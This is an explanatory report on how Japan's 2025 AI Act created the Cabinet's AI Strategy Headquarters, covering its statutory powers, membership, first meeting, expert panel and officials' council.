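# The Founding and Membership of Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters

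## Why Japan created a new AI body by law

The AI Strategy Headquarters (人工知能戦略本部) is the Cabinet body that drafts Japan's national AI plan and coordinates the ministries' AI work. The Prime Minister heads it, and all the other ministers of state are members. A law to promote AI research and use, commonly called the AI Act, created the Headquarters (Act No. 53 of 2025; Japanese Law Translation, 2025). The Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025 (Cabinet Office, *AI Strategy Headquarters (First Meeting): Summary of Proceedings*, 2025).

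### The Cabinet, the Cabinet Office and a "headquarters"

The Headquarters belongs to the Cabinet (内閣), while the Cabinet Office (内閣府) does its administrative work. The Cabinet is the Prime Minister and the ministers of state acting together, and it makes the government's highest decisions. The Cabinet Office is a department with its own civil servants, also headed by the Prime Minister. Article 4 of the Cabinet Office Establishment Act, which the Cabinet Office's *Comparison of Old and New Provisions* (2025) reproduces, makes the department responsible for the planning and coordination that keep the ministries' measures consistent.

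A headquarters (本部) is a group of ministers that a law places in the Cabinet to advance one policy across all the ministries. Japan already had headquarters for intellectual property (under a 2002 law), the oceans (2007), space (2008), and health and medicine (2014). The Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Materials for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau* (2025) mentions these precedents and gives the fullest account of why the government wanted another headquarters. The Cabinet Office's science, technology and innovation secretariat wrote the paper in January 2025 for the Bureau, which examines government bills before they reach the Diet, Japan's parliament. The copy used here comes from a lawyer's website.

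There is also a precedent for placing a headquarters in the Cabinet and its staff in the Cabinet Office. A 2015 law moved the staff of the intellectual property, ocean and space headquarters from the Cabinet Secretariat, which directly serves the Cabinet, to the Cabinet Office, but left the headquarters themselves in the Cabinet. The drafters of the AI Act chose the same arrangement because they considered AI a specialised and permanent field of policy, the kind of work the Cabinet Office exists to coordinate. They also thought no single ministry was suitable, because AI policy involves the national security staff, the Digital Agency and the ministries responsible for communications, industry and education.

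### The council and the officials' meeting that came first

Before the Act, the government relied on less formal arrangements. On 9 May 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading quickly, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced a "strategic conference" of experts and officials, as Jiji Press reported in *AI Strategy Council to Be Created* (2023). This body, the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), was able to meet two days later because it needed no statute. Jiji Press's report of the first meeting, *AI Strategy Council Holds First Session* (2023), lists company executives, university researchers and a lawyer among the members, with University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo as chair. Kishida asked officials to speed up their work on AI so that it could feed into the economic policy guidelines due the following month.

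The council advised the government but did little to get some twenty ministries and agencies to work from the same plan. To do that, the ministries agreed on 26 December 2024 to hold a regular meeting of senior officials, with the minister for science and technology policy as chair and the Digital Minister as adviser. Under the Cabinet Office's *On Holding the Meeting of Ministries and Agencies Concerned with Promoting AI Strategy* (2024), officials would exchange information and opinions, coordinate, and consider measures together, normally behind closed doors. Under this kind of agreement, the chair, Minoru Kiuchi, could do little more than ask the ministries to cooperate. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes (2024), he closed the half-hour first session by saying that the Cabinet Office would show leadership but needed the ministries' cooperation, and asked them for it.

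Neither the AI Strategy Council nor the officials' meeting seems to have been formally ended. At the council's fourteenth meeting, on 2 June 2025, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba promised a headquarters and a new panel of experts by autumn, and asked the council's members to continue helping on the new panel. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting (2025) record no decision to dissolve the council. The officials' meeting gained an obvious successor on 12 September 2025, when the Headquarters set up its own officials' council through *On Holding the AI Strategy Promotion Council* (2025). It is unclear whether the ministries ever cancelled their December 2024 agreement. Most likely, both bodies simply stopped meeting, as bodies based on an announcement or an agreement can.

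### From a speech to a statute

The political commitment began with one sentence in Ishiba's policy speech to the Diet on 4 October 2024, which the Cabinet Office's January 2025 paper quotes. In a passage about innovation and start-ups, he said that the government would make Japan an easier place to develop and deploy AI and would strengthen the "control tower" function of its AI policy. Control tower (司令塔) is the usual Japanese metaphor for central direction of policy. Ishiba did not promise a new body in that sentence.

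The drafters decided almost immediately to create a new body. The Cabinet Office's November 2024 version of the *Explanatory Materials* already has a section on establishing a headquarters, with circles in place of the undecided part of its name. The December 2024 *Outline of the Bill on Promoting Research, Development and Use of AI-related Technology* uses the tentative name "AI Strategy Headquarters". By the end of that month, the government had published a draft interim report by the AI Strategy Council and a companion study group on AI regulation, and Ishiba had told Kiuchi to prepare the bill quickly.

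The final interim report followed in February 2025. According to Kiuchi's summary in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policy* (2025), it called for a basic plan and a stronger control tower with a view of the whole field. Kiuchi later told the council that the bill had built on this report. This official account may be accurate for much of the bill, but the drafting papers show that officials were already planning the Headquarters about three months before the final report recommended stronger direction. The bill and the report were prepared in parallel, and the secretariat that drafted the bill also presented the draft report to the ministries, so the report cannot be treated as an independent source of the idea.

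The government submitted the bill to the Diet in 2025. Two supplementary resolutions, the non-binding requests that a committee attaches to a bill, are the clearest evidence of what legislators wanted from the Headquarters. The House of Representatives Committee on Cabinet's *Supplementary Resolution* (2025), dated 24 April, has fifteen items, two of them about the Headquarters. In one, the committee asks the government to remove the divisions between ministries "as far as possible" and to recruit AI specialists from the private sector for the secretariat. In the other, it asks the government to promptly set up a body of outside experts who could advise the Headquarters, including people who know the ethical, legal and social problems of AI.

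The upper house committee made the same requests on 27 May. The House of Councillors Committee on Cabinet's *Supplementary Resolution* (2025) drops the words "as far as possible", but it has a narrower target, the harm that ministerial divisions cause, whereas the lower house had named the divisions themselves. The request for experts addressed a gap in the January draft, whose chapter on the Headquarters provides for ministers and administrative support but has no article on standing outside advisers. The AI Strategy Council had existed to provide such advisers.

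Neither resolution disputes the need for a headquarters, but both express doubt about whether meetings of ministers would change how their ministries behave. The Cabinet Office's June 2025 minutes reproduce Kiuchi's list of the main issues in the Diet. The list includes human-centred AI, innovation policy, the use of AI by national and local government, training, and risks such as deepfakes and discrimination, but not the Headquarters. A minister's list is selective, and committee resolutions tend to contain what the parties could agree on, so these sources may omit sharper objections raised in debate.

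The Diet enacted the law on 28 May 2025. It was promulgated on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on the national plan and the Headquarters took effect later because the drafters had allowed up to three months for preparation. The Cabinet Office's *State of Deliberations in the AI Strategy Expert Panel* (2025) gives 1 September as the date the whole Act came into force.

### The drafters' case

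The January 2025 paper begins by arguing that AI develops differently from most technologies. In most fields, a discovery passes through applied research, product development and adoption in turn, and a government can assign each stage to a different office. In AI, the paper argues, the stages are short and overlap. With large language models, for example, a breakthrough in basic research led straight to generative AI and to rapid use across society. A policy that covers only research, or only use, will therefore miss part of what is going on. The paper adds that AI has military as well as civilian uses, and that it needs computing facilities and data on such a large scale that it makes sense to share them.

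Two framework laws already dealt with AI in part. The Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Act of 1995 covers research and development. The Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society, of 2021, covers the use of information through digital technology, and its definition of a digital society mentions AI by name. The coordinating body for the first law is the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), and for the second it is the Digital Society Promotion Council. On the drafters' reading, neither law and neither body covers the whole path from basic research to everyday use. Neither law contains principles or measures framed around national security.

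They argued that AI therefore needed its own principles, plan and headquarters. The case for creating the headquarters by statute, rather than by a Prime Minister's announcement like Kishida's for the council, was that two older bodies already handled parts of AI policy, and only a law would make it clear that the new one was in charge. A law could also fix its duties and spell out its power to ask ministries and other public bodies for documents and cooperation. This is the strongest part of the case, and Kiuchi's appeal to the ministries in December 2024 illustrates it.

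The drafters modeled the form of the law on the Act on Promotion of Healthcare Policy of 2014, which also joins research to practical use under one plan, and compared the two laws' articles in a long table. The laws set up closely matching headquarters, with the Prime Minister as head, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and a dedicated minister as deputies, all other ministers as members, and the Cabinet Office doing the administrative work. The health law also has a second plan, for medical research, which defines the role of a research agency created at the same time. The AI bill created no agency, so the drafters left out the second plan.

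The government's public explanation was simpler. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Bill* says that Japan was behind in AI and that its people were uneasy about it. It puts private investment in AI in 2023 at about $0.7 billion in Japan, twelfth in the world, against $67.2 billion in the United States. In the surveys it cites, 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, against 46% in the United States, and only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe. These figures may justify a law, but they don't show which group of ministers should coordinate it.

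Some of the drafters' reasoning entered the statute. Article 1, in the Japanese text published by Japanese Law Translation (2025), places the Headquarters alongside the science and digital society laws and provides that AI measures are to work together with measures under both. The drafters also wrote into the bill a principle of integrated policy, from basic research to use, and gave it as the reason for having a separate plan and headquarters.

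### Widening an existing body instead

The obvious alternative was to extend the remit of CSTI or the Digital Society Promotion Council. The drafters justified a new body by citing the limits of the two existing framework laws, but the Diet can amend a framework law as easily as it can pass a new one. The AI bill itself amended the Cabinet Office Establishment Act to make the Cabinet Office responsible for both AI research and AI use. A similar clause could have added use and national security to CSTI's work.

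The paper also weakens its own claim that AI had outgrown science policy. It chooses the Cabinet Office's science, technology and innovation secretariat to take on the new duties because most AI work at present involves promoting research and is close to science policy. This reasoning about the staff seems to apply at least partly to the council too.

The new body did not take duties away from existing ones, either. The drafters left the Digital Agency's duties unchanged because AI was only a small part of digital policy. The new body was itself meant to be a control tower, and their outline of the future national plan included an entry for cooperation with "other control-tower councils".

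Still, widening an existing council had problems too. AI policy includes policing, schools, defence and copyright, so a science council responsible for all of it would have done much of its work outside science. The digital council would have had the same problem with basic research. Extending either council would also have left the other with a claim to part of the field, and the drafters wanted to settle who was in charge. Past governments had dealt with the same difficulty by passing special laws, for space and health on the science side and for cybersecurity and public data on the digital side. Creating a new headquarters followed this precedent and let the drafters copy articles from the earlier laws.

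Making the AI Strategy Council permanent would not have been enough, because outside experts cannot direct ministries. This is a reason for a statute that names one group of ministers as the lead, but it is less certain that the group had to be new. Creating a new one was a reasonable choice, based largely on precedent.

The Headquarters is no longer the only place where the government makes AI policy. On 7 July 2026, the government decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal frameworks for developing and using AI, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). It chose to form this council by reorganising a digital reform council from Kishida's time, an option that the drafters of the AI Act had passed over.

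## What the Act says about its head, members and powers

The drafters wanted a statute to settle who leads on AI policy, and they did this in the ten short articles of Chapter IV of the AI Act (Articles 19 to 28). Chapter III has a single article, Article 18, on the AI Basic Plan. The Diet passed the provisions on duties and membership as they stood in the January 2025 draft, so the Cabinet Office's drafting paper is a good guide to what they mean.

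### Duties and members

Article 19 places the Headquarters in the Cabinet to advance AI measures "comprehensively and systematically". The drafters used this phrase to mean looking at all the ministries' measures together, adjusting them to fit the government's overall direction, dividing up the work and writing the result into a plan. They put "strategy" in the name because they wanted the body to take a long view of Japan's competitiveness.

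Article 20 gives the Headquarters two duties. One is to draft the AI Basic Plan and promote its implementation, which the drafters explain as prompting the ministries to carry out their parts, for instance by following up on progress. The other is to plan and propose other important AI measures and coordinate them across the government. The Act does not define "important", so the Headquarters can take up almost any AI question it considers important. But the ministries still run their own programmes, and the chapter gives the Headquarters no money to distribute.

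Articles 21 to 24 deal with membership. The Prime Minister is the head ("chairperson" in the government's translation), manages the Headquarters' work and directs its staff. The two deputy heads are the Chief Cabinet Secretary, who runs the Cabinet Secretariat and is the government's main spokesperson, and the Minister for AI Strategy. The Act defines the Minister for AI Strategy only by task, as a minister of state who, on the Prime Minister's orders, helps the Prime Minister promote AI research and use. The Act creates no ministry for this minister, and the Prime Minister can give the post to someone who has other portfolios.

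Every other minister of state is an ordinary member. A Prime Minister therefore cannot leave a minister out, and the membership changes automatically with the Cabinet. Outside experts and civil servants have no seats. Chapter IV has no rules on how often the Headquarters meets, how many ministers must attend or what happens when they disagree. If they do, the Prime Minister's ordinary authority over ministers, including the power to dismiss them, probably matters more than anything in the chapter.

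### Requests for documents and help

Article 25 contains the only power the Headquarters can use on others, and it has two levels. The Headquarters may request (求める) documents, opinions, explanations and other cooperation from public bodies when it considers this necessary for its duties. These bodies are the ministries and agencies, local governments, and various corporations set up by national or local government. The drafting paper's examples include the research institute RIKEN, public universities and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology.

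When the Headquarters considers it "particularly necessary", it may also ask (依頼する) anyone else for cooperation. This second paragraph covers companies, but the drafters mainly intended it for hearings with outside experts whose knowledge the ministers lacked. Neither paragraph sets a penalty for refusing.

The power to request material is more useful for reaching bodies outside central government, and those whose heads are not ministers, such as the Personal Information Protection Commission, than for reaching ministries, whose heads are already members of the Headquarters. It also gives the officials who serve the Headquarters a legal basis for requests to other ministries, which the December 2024 agreement between ministries did not provide.

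### The Cabinet Office's part

Article 26 assigns the Headquarters' administrative work to the Cabinet Office. Article 27 makes the Prime Minister the "competent minister" for the Headquarters, meaning the minister formally responsible for it under the Cabinet Act. Article 28 leaves the remaining details to a cabinet order, which the Cabinet can issue without a vote in the Diet.

The Cabinet used this power to issue the AI Strategy Headquarters Order (Cabinet Order No. 281 of 2025). Article 1 of the order is the legal basis for the expert panel, according to the Cabinet Office's draft decision on the panel, and Article 2 is the basis for the officials' council. The Cabinet can thus change the rules for these two bodies fairly easily, whereas changing the rules on the Headquarters' head, members or duties requires amending the Act.

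The Act allowed up to three months to prepare for Chapters III and IV. The drafting paper cites laws on intellectual property, the oceans and space that allowed the same period. The two chapters had to start together because, under Article 18, the Headquarters drafts the plan. According to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act, they came into force on 1 September 2025, just within the limit.

The changes to the Cabinet Office Establishment Act had the same delayed start. That law divides the Cabinet Office's work into helping the Cabinet with important policies and running business of its own. The AI Act added an item on AI to each category. The first item covers basic policy for AI research and use, and the second covers the "promotion of measures" on AI. The drafters chose that phrase because the Cabinet Office would support measures that other ministries carry out. On this reading, the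 new task did not overlap with any ministry's existing work. A change to Article 40-4 assigned both items to the science, technology and innovation secretariat.

The secretariat contains an AI policy office (人工知能政策推進室), which issued the Cabinet Office's June 2026 call for comments on the second AI Basic Plan. The notice does not give the office's size or start date, and the AI Act does not mention the office. In its August 2026 staffing request, the Cabinet Office asked for 155 additional posts across the organisation and for two new senior posts in science, technology and innovation, but did not specify how many people would work on "AI transformation", the government's term for reorganising work around AI.

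The secretariat also seems to have been short of legal expertise. In a recruitment notice from the same month, it sought one part-time adviser with about ten years' experience of legislation and knowledge of AI law, to start on 1 October 2026. The adviser would research future AI legislation and help coordinate the ministries involved.

### The same ministers twice

Under Article 18, the Headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, and the Prime Minister asks the Cabinet to adopt it and then publishes it without delay. Changes to the plan follow the same process. The plan must contain a basic policy, the measures the government should take, and whatever else is needed to advance them. The article sets no deadline for the first plan or interval for revising it.

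The Headquarters and the Cabinet have the same members, so the Cabinet's adoption of a plan is not an independent check on the draft the Headquarters approved. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the Headquarters approved the draft of the second plan without changes on 10 July 2026, in a meeting that ran from 8:35 to 8:45. The Cabinet adopted the plan four days later, as the law firm network One Asia Lawyers Group notes in *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026). Ministers can hardly have negotiated a national plan in ten minutes, so officials must have settled the text beforehand.

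The Cabinet's decision still has a legal purpose. The Prime Minister directs the ministries under Article 6 of the Cabinet Act on the basis of policies the Cabinet has decided, and a draft from the Headquarters is not such a policy. The reason the ministers also need to meet as a headquarters first is less clear, since the Cabinet could have told the Cabinet Office to write a draft.

The Cabinet cannot abolish the Headquarters or drop its duties on its own, because the Diet would have to change the Act. By contrast, the Cabinet needed only its own decision, on 20 October 2026, to replace Kishida's digital reform council with the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *Government Sets Up AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council* (2026).

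The Act also guarantees a minister for AI policy and an office that must serve the Headquarters, and it lets them request material. The minister and the office are probably the most valuable part of the arrangement because they can work on AI between meetings, while most other members are busy running their ministries. The government could have provided both without a headquarters, but a later government could then have removed them just as easily.

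### Older headquarters and the cybersecurity one

The ocean headquarters also consists of the Prime Minister and all the other ministers. The drafting paper reproduces the ocean law's article on cooperation, which has the same two levels as Article 25 and almost the same wording. The intellectual property law has a matching article too. The power to request material is thus standard for such bodies rather than designed for AI.

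The laws differ more on the plan. The intellectual property law requires the headquarters itself to draw it up, while the AI Act and the ocean law give that responsibility to the government. Under the ocean law, the government "must" make a plan (定めなければならない), whereas Article 18 of the AI Act uses the slightly softer "is to" (定めるものとする).

Since its reorganisation in July 2025, the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters has, like the AI Strategy Headquarters, had the Prime Minister as head and all the ministers as members. Ishiba held its first meeting on 1 July, where participants discussed the next national cybersecurity strategy and a basic policy under the new Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters* (2025). That law requires operators of essential infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The AI Strategy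 Headquarters has no comparable law. A headquarters of all the ministers can therefore oversee binding rules, but other legal provisions have to create them.

### No power over companies

Articles 19 to 28 do not allow the Headquarters to fine a company, license an AI system or order a developer to change or withdraw one. The Act's provisions on safety and misuse are in other articles, which assign the work to "the national government" (国) without naming the Headquarters. Under Article 13, the national government prepares guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice based on the results.

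These two articles took effect in June 2025, before the Headquarters existed. A government paper from that month assigned work on the guidelines to the Cabinet Office, along with four topics to investigate: how major industries use AI, what the main developers do about safety, new technology and its uses, and violations of people's rights.

The Headquarters still takes part in this work through its duty to plan and coordinate important measures. It adopted the AI guidelines on 19 December 2025, according to One Asia Lawyers. The drafters also expected it to lead Japan's work on international AI rules, such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, although Article 17 again mentions only the national government.

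The headquarters is open to the criticism that it lacks force. According to One Asia Lawyers, only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, in substance addresses companies, and the Act contains no penalties. Under Article 7, businesses using AI "must cooperate" with government measures, while researchers and citizens need only try to. But without a penalty, a company that refuses risks little more than its reputation and its relations with the government. The lawyers do not conclude that companies can ignore the Act, because in their view the guidelines set the standard of conduct in practice.

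At the first meeting of the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, on 22 October 2026, outside experts asked the government to clarify which body leads on regulation, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *Minutes of AI Reform Council's First Meeting* (2026). The Headquarters had been at work for more than a year by then, but its statutory duty to coordinate AI policy had evidently not settled the question.

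The government replies that the Act was never meant to work alone. Its one-page overview presents the law as an addition to the Criminal Code and industry-specific laws, which already have penalties. Beyond those laws, Kiuchi's July 2025 slides describe national guidelines that businesses cooperate with, and investigations that lead to guidance and advice. The drafters also argued that non-binding guidelines were enough to follow the international norms, which do not necessarily call for countries to impose binding rules on their people.

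This reply is fairly convincing for fraud or a faulty medical device, where the police or a ministry can already act. It is weaker for a general-purpose model whose dangers appear before anyone has committed a crime and which may not fall under any one industry's law. The Act lets the government investigate and give advice in such a case, but does not let it compel compliance.

The Act's second supplementary article requires the government to review how the Act is working and take any measures it finds necessary. The drafters explain in their paper that the review could lead to new legislation if risks not yet visible in 2025 appeared later. The government has since begun such a review, and in November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed safety duties for providers of high-performance AI and orders backed by penalties, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review Considers Safety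 Duties and Penalty-Backed Orders* (2026).

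## The first meeting and the advisory bodies it created

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba chaired the Headquarters' first meeting on 12 September 2025. Mehta (2025), in *Japanese Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announces resignation*, reported that Ishiba had announced his resignation on 7 September, after less than a year in office. According to *Japanese Prime Minister Ishiba Steps Down*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, he was responding to pressure from within his Liberal Democratic Party after two national elections had cost the ruling coalition its majority in both houses. The ministers therefore began work on a national plan that would have to be completed under his successor.

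### Twenty minutes at the Prime Minister's Office

The meeting lasted from 10:15 to 10:35. Sixteen ministers attended besides Ishiba, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. Three other ministers were absent: the justice minister, Finance Minister Katsunobu Kato, and Manabu Sakai, chair of the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police. Junior ministers from the justice and finance ministries and the Cabinet Office also attended.

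Minoru Kiuchi, the first Minister for AI Strategy, introduced the agenda, and the ministers made no changes to the items they had to approve. Thirteen ministers then spoke, Kiuchi passed on statements from Kato and Sakai, and Ishiba closed the meeting. There were sixteen statements in twenty minutes, or little more than a minute each, so the ministers were almost certainly delivering prepared remarks. *AI Strategic Headquarters* (2025), a two-sentence English record from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, refers to "discussions", but in the Cabinet Office's much longer summary no minister answers another.

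The main paper was a draft outline of the AI Basic Plan. The Japan Times reported that the outline had four policies: using more AI, building up Japan's ability to develop it, taking the lead in governance, and continuing to change society to suit AI. Prime Minister Ishiba told Kiuchi to start preparing the plan along four lines that closely match these, so officials had evidently settled the plan's structure before he gave his instructions.

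His first direction was to use AI. Ishiba argued that applying it to practical problems improves the technology and encourages more development in Japan, citing care robots and monitoring systems for elderly people as examples. He also wanted the government to use AI itself and to reform regulations in advance, on the assumption that people will use AI. The second direction was to create AI, with support for foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) and for "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Creating AI would also require data centres, electricity and communications networks.

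The third direction was to make AI more trustworthy. Ishiba asked for the guidelines and investigations that the Act provides for, and for Japan to lead on international rules. The fourth was to work alongside AI. He expected AI to change employment and industry profoundly, and told Kiuchi to include the necessary changes to institutions and jobs in the plan.

Internal Affairs Minister Seiichiro Murakami gave the most worried statement. He said that AI was advancing at "super speed", and that people had raised the problems of its military use abroad and of humans losing control of it. He wanted the government to study other countries' strategies properly and bring in highly specialised people before settling its own strategy. None of the other ministers discussed the loss of control. Ishiba's remarks on trustworthiness dealt with the narrower problem of people using AI for improper purposes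 or in improper ways.

Defence Minister Gen Nakatani, by contrast, spoke of Japan's need for more military AI. He said AI now decides the outcome of battles, and that his ministry was concentrating on using it to detect and identify targets and for command and control. He expected it to speed up decisions and reduce the workload of personnel.

Children's Minister Junko Mihara said that her agency had published a handbook in March to help local governments and childcare providers use generative AI, but that people were also using the technology to make sexual deepfakes of children. In *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025), a translated news article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), Kiuchi said that the government had already started preliminary inquiries into sexual deepfakes and AI in recruitment, without waiting for the Headquarters. Sakamaki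 (2025) picked out the same two risks in *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act*.

Sakai said the police were using AI to find online posts that recruit people for crimes, but had also dealt with a case in which someone used AI to write ransomware. Most of the other ministers described programmes their ministries already ran, such as a generative model for farming and automation on building sites. Digital Minister Masaaki Taira warned about foreign technology, saying that it matters a great deal where an AI system was "born" and "raised".

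The statements involved little coordination. Several ministers promised to cooperate with other ministries, but none asked another minister for anything specific. Kiuchi ended his statement with a general request for proposals and cooperation, much as he had at the officials' meeting in December 2024. He also said that the government would revise the plan at least once a year, which the Act does not require.

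### Closed meetings, published papers

The ministers adopted one page of operating rules that morning. The Headquarters meets in private. In principle it publishes a summary after each meeting and releases the papers promptly, but the Prime Minister, as head, can withhold any part of either. Whoever submitted a paper can also block its publication by refusing consent.

The three deputy chief cabinet secretaries attend every meeting. They are the Chief Cabinet Secretary's deputies, by custom two members of the Diet and one career official, and they handle much of the everyday work of settling differences between ministries. The rules also let the Headquarters invite other people when necessary. The Act leaves gaps on attendance, voting and the frequency of meetings, which the rules do not fill. The Prime Minister decides anything the rules do not cover.

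The nine-page summary of the first meeting is fairly informative for a closed session, since it attributes a statement to each speaker. But it gives only the gist of their remarks, and the government decides what to include.

### The expert panel

At the same meeting, the ministers created the AI Strategy Expert Panel (人工知能戦略専門調査会) under the cabinet order on the Headquarters. The panel's role under the founding decision is to examine specialist questions about the AI guidelines, the state's investigations and the AI Basic Plan, and it can also examine others about AI research and use.

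The Prime Minister appoints members with expert knowledge of AI, and the members elect their own chair. The panel may hear from outsiders and set up working groups. The decision does not set the number of members or their term of office. It also does not require the Headquarters to follow the panel's advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

The Cabinet Office's list has 16 founding members. Earlier rosters show that 13 of them had already advised the government as members of the AI Strategy Council or its companion study group.

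| Background | From the AI Strategy Council | From the study group only | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Yutaka Matsuo, Arisa Ema and Yoshihiro Kawahara (University of Tokyo); Shinichi Yamaguchi (International University of Japan) | Naoto Ikegai (Hitotsubashi University) | |
| Law firm | Atsushi Okada (Mori Hamada & Matsumoto) | Shinnosuke Fukuoka (Nishimura & Asahi) | |
| Company | Hiroaki Kitano (Sony Group); Yohei Sadoshima (Cork); Kunihiro Tanaka (Sakura Internet) | Miho Naganuma (NEC) | Ren Ito (Sakana AI); Yosuke Okada (ABEJA); Masaya Mori (Hakuhodo DY Holdings) |
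| Public or international body | | Akiko Murakami (AI Safety Institute); Yuko Harayama (Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI) | |

All eight members of the AI Strategy Council moved to the panel, which supports the view that the panel replaced the council in practice. Matsuo had chaired both the council and the study group, and the panel's members elected him chair too. He was still chair in June 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's record of the sixth meeting.

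The panel includes people who work on the ethical, legal and social problems of AI, as both Diet committees had asked. It has no one from a consumer organisation, although the study group had included Yuka Kakinuma of a national association of consumer advisers. It also has no one from a trade union, even though Ishiba had just made employment part of the plan.

### What the panel discussed on 19 September

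The panel met a week after the ministers, for an hour and forty minutes, five times as long as the ministers' meeting. All 16 members took part, four of them online, and officials from more than a dozen ministries and agencies observed. The Cabinet Office's summary records the members' comments on the draft outline and the coming guidelines.

Members broadly agreed on where Japan might compete, and several recommended physical AI and AI for scientific research. Mori said that private investment in AI was about ten times as high in China as in Japan, and about a hundred times as high in the United States, so Japan should build on its manufacturing data and its skilled workers' know-how instead of simply trying to catch up. Ito favoured keeping several models in use so that the country would not depend too heavily on any one. Kitano wanted the government to think further ahead, for instance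 to an economy in which AI and robots automatically earn about 30% of GDP.

The members differed more over rules. Ikegai, a law professor, wanted a specific code of conduct for developers of foundation models that meet certain conditions, drawing on the Hiroshima AI Process and the EU's code of practice. He thought the AI Act's duty on businesses could work with copyright law as a form of "co-regulation", in which public law sets the framework and companies help work out the detail. Fukuoka suggested discussing third-party certification and considering a compensation fund for harm.

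Naganuma, presenting the companies' case, said that businesses were already improving their own practices and asked for guidelines that were effective without adding to the burden. She wanted the government to adopt existing international frameworks and to spare companies from checking the new guidelines against many older ones. Yosuke Okada thought that laws and guidelines might not keep up with AI, so companies should build their own systems of governance. Atsushi Okada was less concerned about the delay, arguing that law normally follows technology. He also argued that legislation suits only some problems and that the courts should decide individual copyright disputes.

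These positions overlap, since Ikegai also wanted to build on existing guidelines and Naganuma accepted that guidelines should have some effect. They disagree about whether the most important developers need their own, more detailed standards. The Act does not resolve this, because Article 13 contains little detail about what the guidelines should cover.

Harayama and Ema were more concerned with the people AI might harm. Harayama asked for early protection of teenagers, whose minds and emotions are still developing, because some effects might be irreversible by the time they were obvious. Ema wanted the plan to mention individual dignity, and to add the word "trustworthy" to its slogan about making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. She also pointed out that the outline covered security and military matters that people in Japan had not debated enough,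 and called for an open discussion. Nakatani had made his statement a week earlier in a closed meeting of ministers.

Kiuchi missed much of this discussion because he left for other official business after six members, four of them from companies, had spoken. Akiko Murakami, who heads the AI Safety Institute, the government body that evaluates AI safety, had just proposed making it the "control tower" for AI safety. Before leaving, Kiuchi agreed that Japan should strengthen the institute. Ikegai, Ema, Naganuma, Fukuoka, Harayama and Yamaguchi spoke after he left. Yamaguchi warned about deepfakes and foreign influence operations in natural-sounding Japanese.

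At the end of the meeting, Koichi Hamano, the head of the secretariat, said that officials would work out numerical targets, a timetable, priorities and arrangements for carrying out the plan. The outline probably had few of these yet.

### The company seats

Seven of the 16 founding members (44%) worked for companies, compared with three of the eight (38%) on the AI Strategy Council. All three people who were new to this work came from companies. The panel's list gives only NEC as Naganuma's affiliation, but the study group's roster lists her first as a working-group head at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

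Some of these companies could gain directly from the plan, because Ishiba had called for support for foundation models, which Sakana AI develops, and data centres, which Sakura Internet runs. The guidelines would also apply to companies on the panel, so its members were advising on standards for their own employers.

Ito told the panel that a company could now build a foundation model for some purposes without the hundreds of billions or trillions of yen once needed, and that a model reflecting Japanese ways of thinking was worth having. The government needs this kind of information to decide how much to spend. As head of operations at a model developer, Ito is well placed to provide it, but his remarks are also a good argument for supporting companies like his.

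The company members also asked for some stricter rules. Tanaka wanted clearer responsibility and more transparency from online platforms over copyright. Sadoshima, whose company represents authors and manga artists, called for openness about training data and a single system for paying rights holders, like the one Japan has for music. He complained specifically about foreign services that use Japanese works freely. Such rules could burden foreign competitors more than Japanese companies.

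Neither the founding decision nor the panel's rules requires members to declare financial interests or to withdraw from a discussion that affects their employer. General rules for public servants may apply to them, but neither document mentions any. The panel's rules deal mainly with procedure: the chair calls the meetings, members may attend online, the sessions are closed, and the chair prepares a summary, which is published after those present have checked it.

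Publishing each member's employer and comments is a partial safeguard. Readers can see that the head of a data-centre company spoke in favour of supporting AI development, but not whether members have shareholdings or second jobs. In slides from May 2024, Matsuo said he had been an outside director of SoftBank Group, a large investor in AI, since 2019. The panel's list gives only his university post, so readers cannot tell from it whether he was still on the board in September 2025.

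The danger is limited because the panel only gives advice and does not award subsidies. But its advice helps determine which problems the plan treats as important, which can matter as much as a vote. A rule on declaring interests would have been easy for the government to adopt. The subject attracted little attention at the time, and The Japan Times did not mention the panel in its report of the ministers' meeting.

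### The officials' council

The Headquarters set up the AI Strategy Promotion Council (人工知能戦略推進会議) to coordinate between ministries, and the council first met in October 2025. The Minister for AI Strategy chairs it. The head of the secretariat acts as chair when necessary, and the secretariat's director-general is vice-chair.

The founding decision for the council lists 39 other officials, mostly bureau chiefs and senior councillors. They come from every ministry and from bodies such as the National Security Secretariat, the Fair Trade Commission, the police, the Imperial Household Agency and the Casino Regulatory Commission. The chair can add more.

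The council is a somewhat stronger version of the officials' meeting of December 2024. Some of its members are more senior. The Financial Services Agency, for example, now sends a bureau chief, whereas the earlier agreement gave its seat to a councillor. The earlier meeting also included two assistant chief cabinet secretaries, senior coordinators in the Cabinet Secretariat, who could stand in for the chair. They have no seats on the new council, so only the minister and the Cabinet Office's secretariat lead it.

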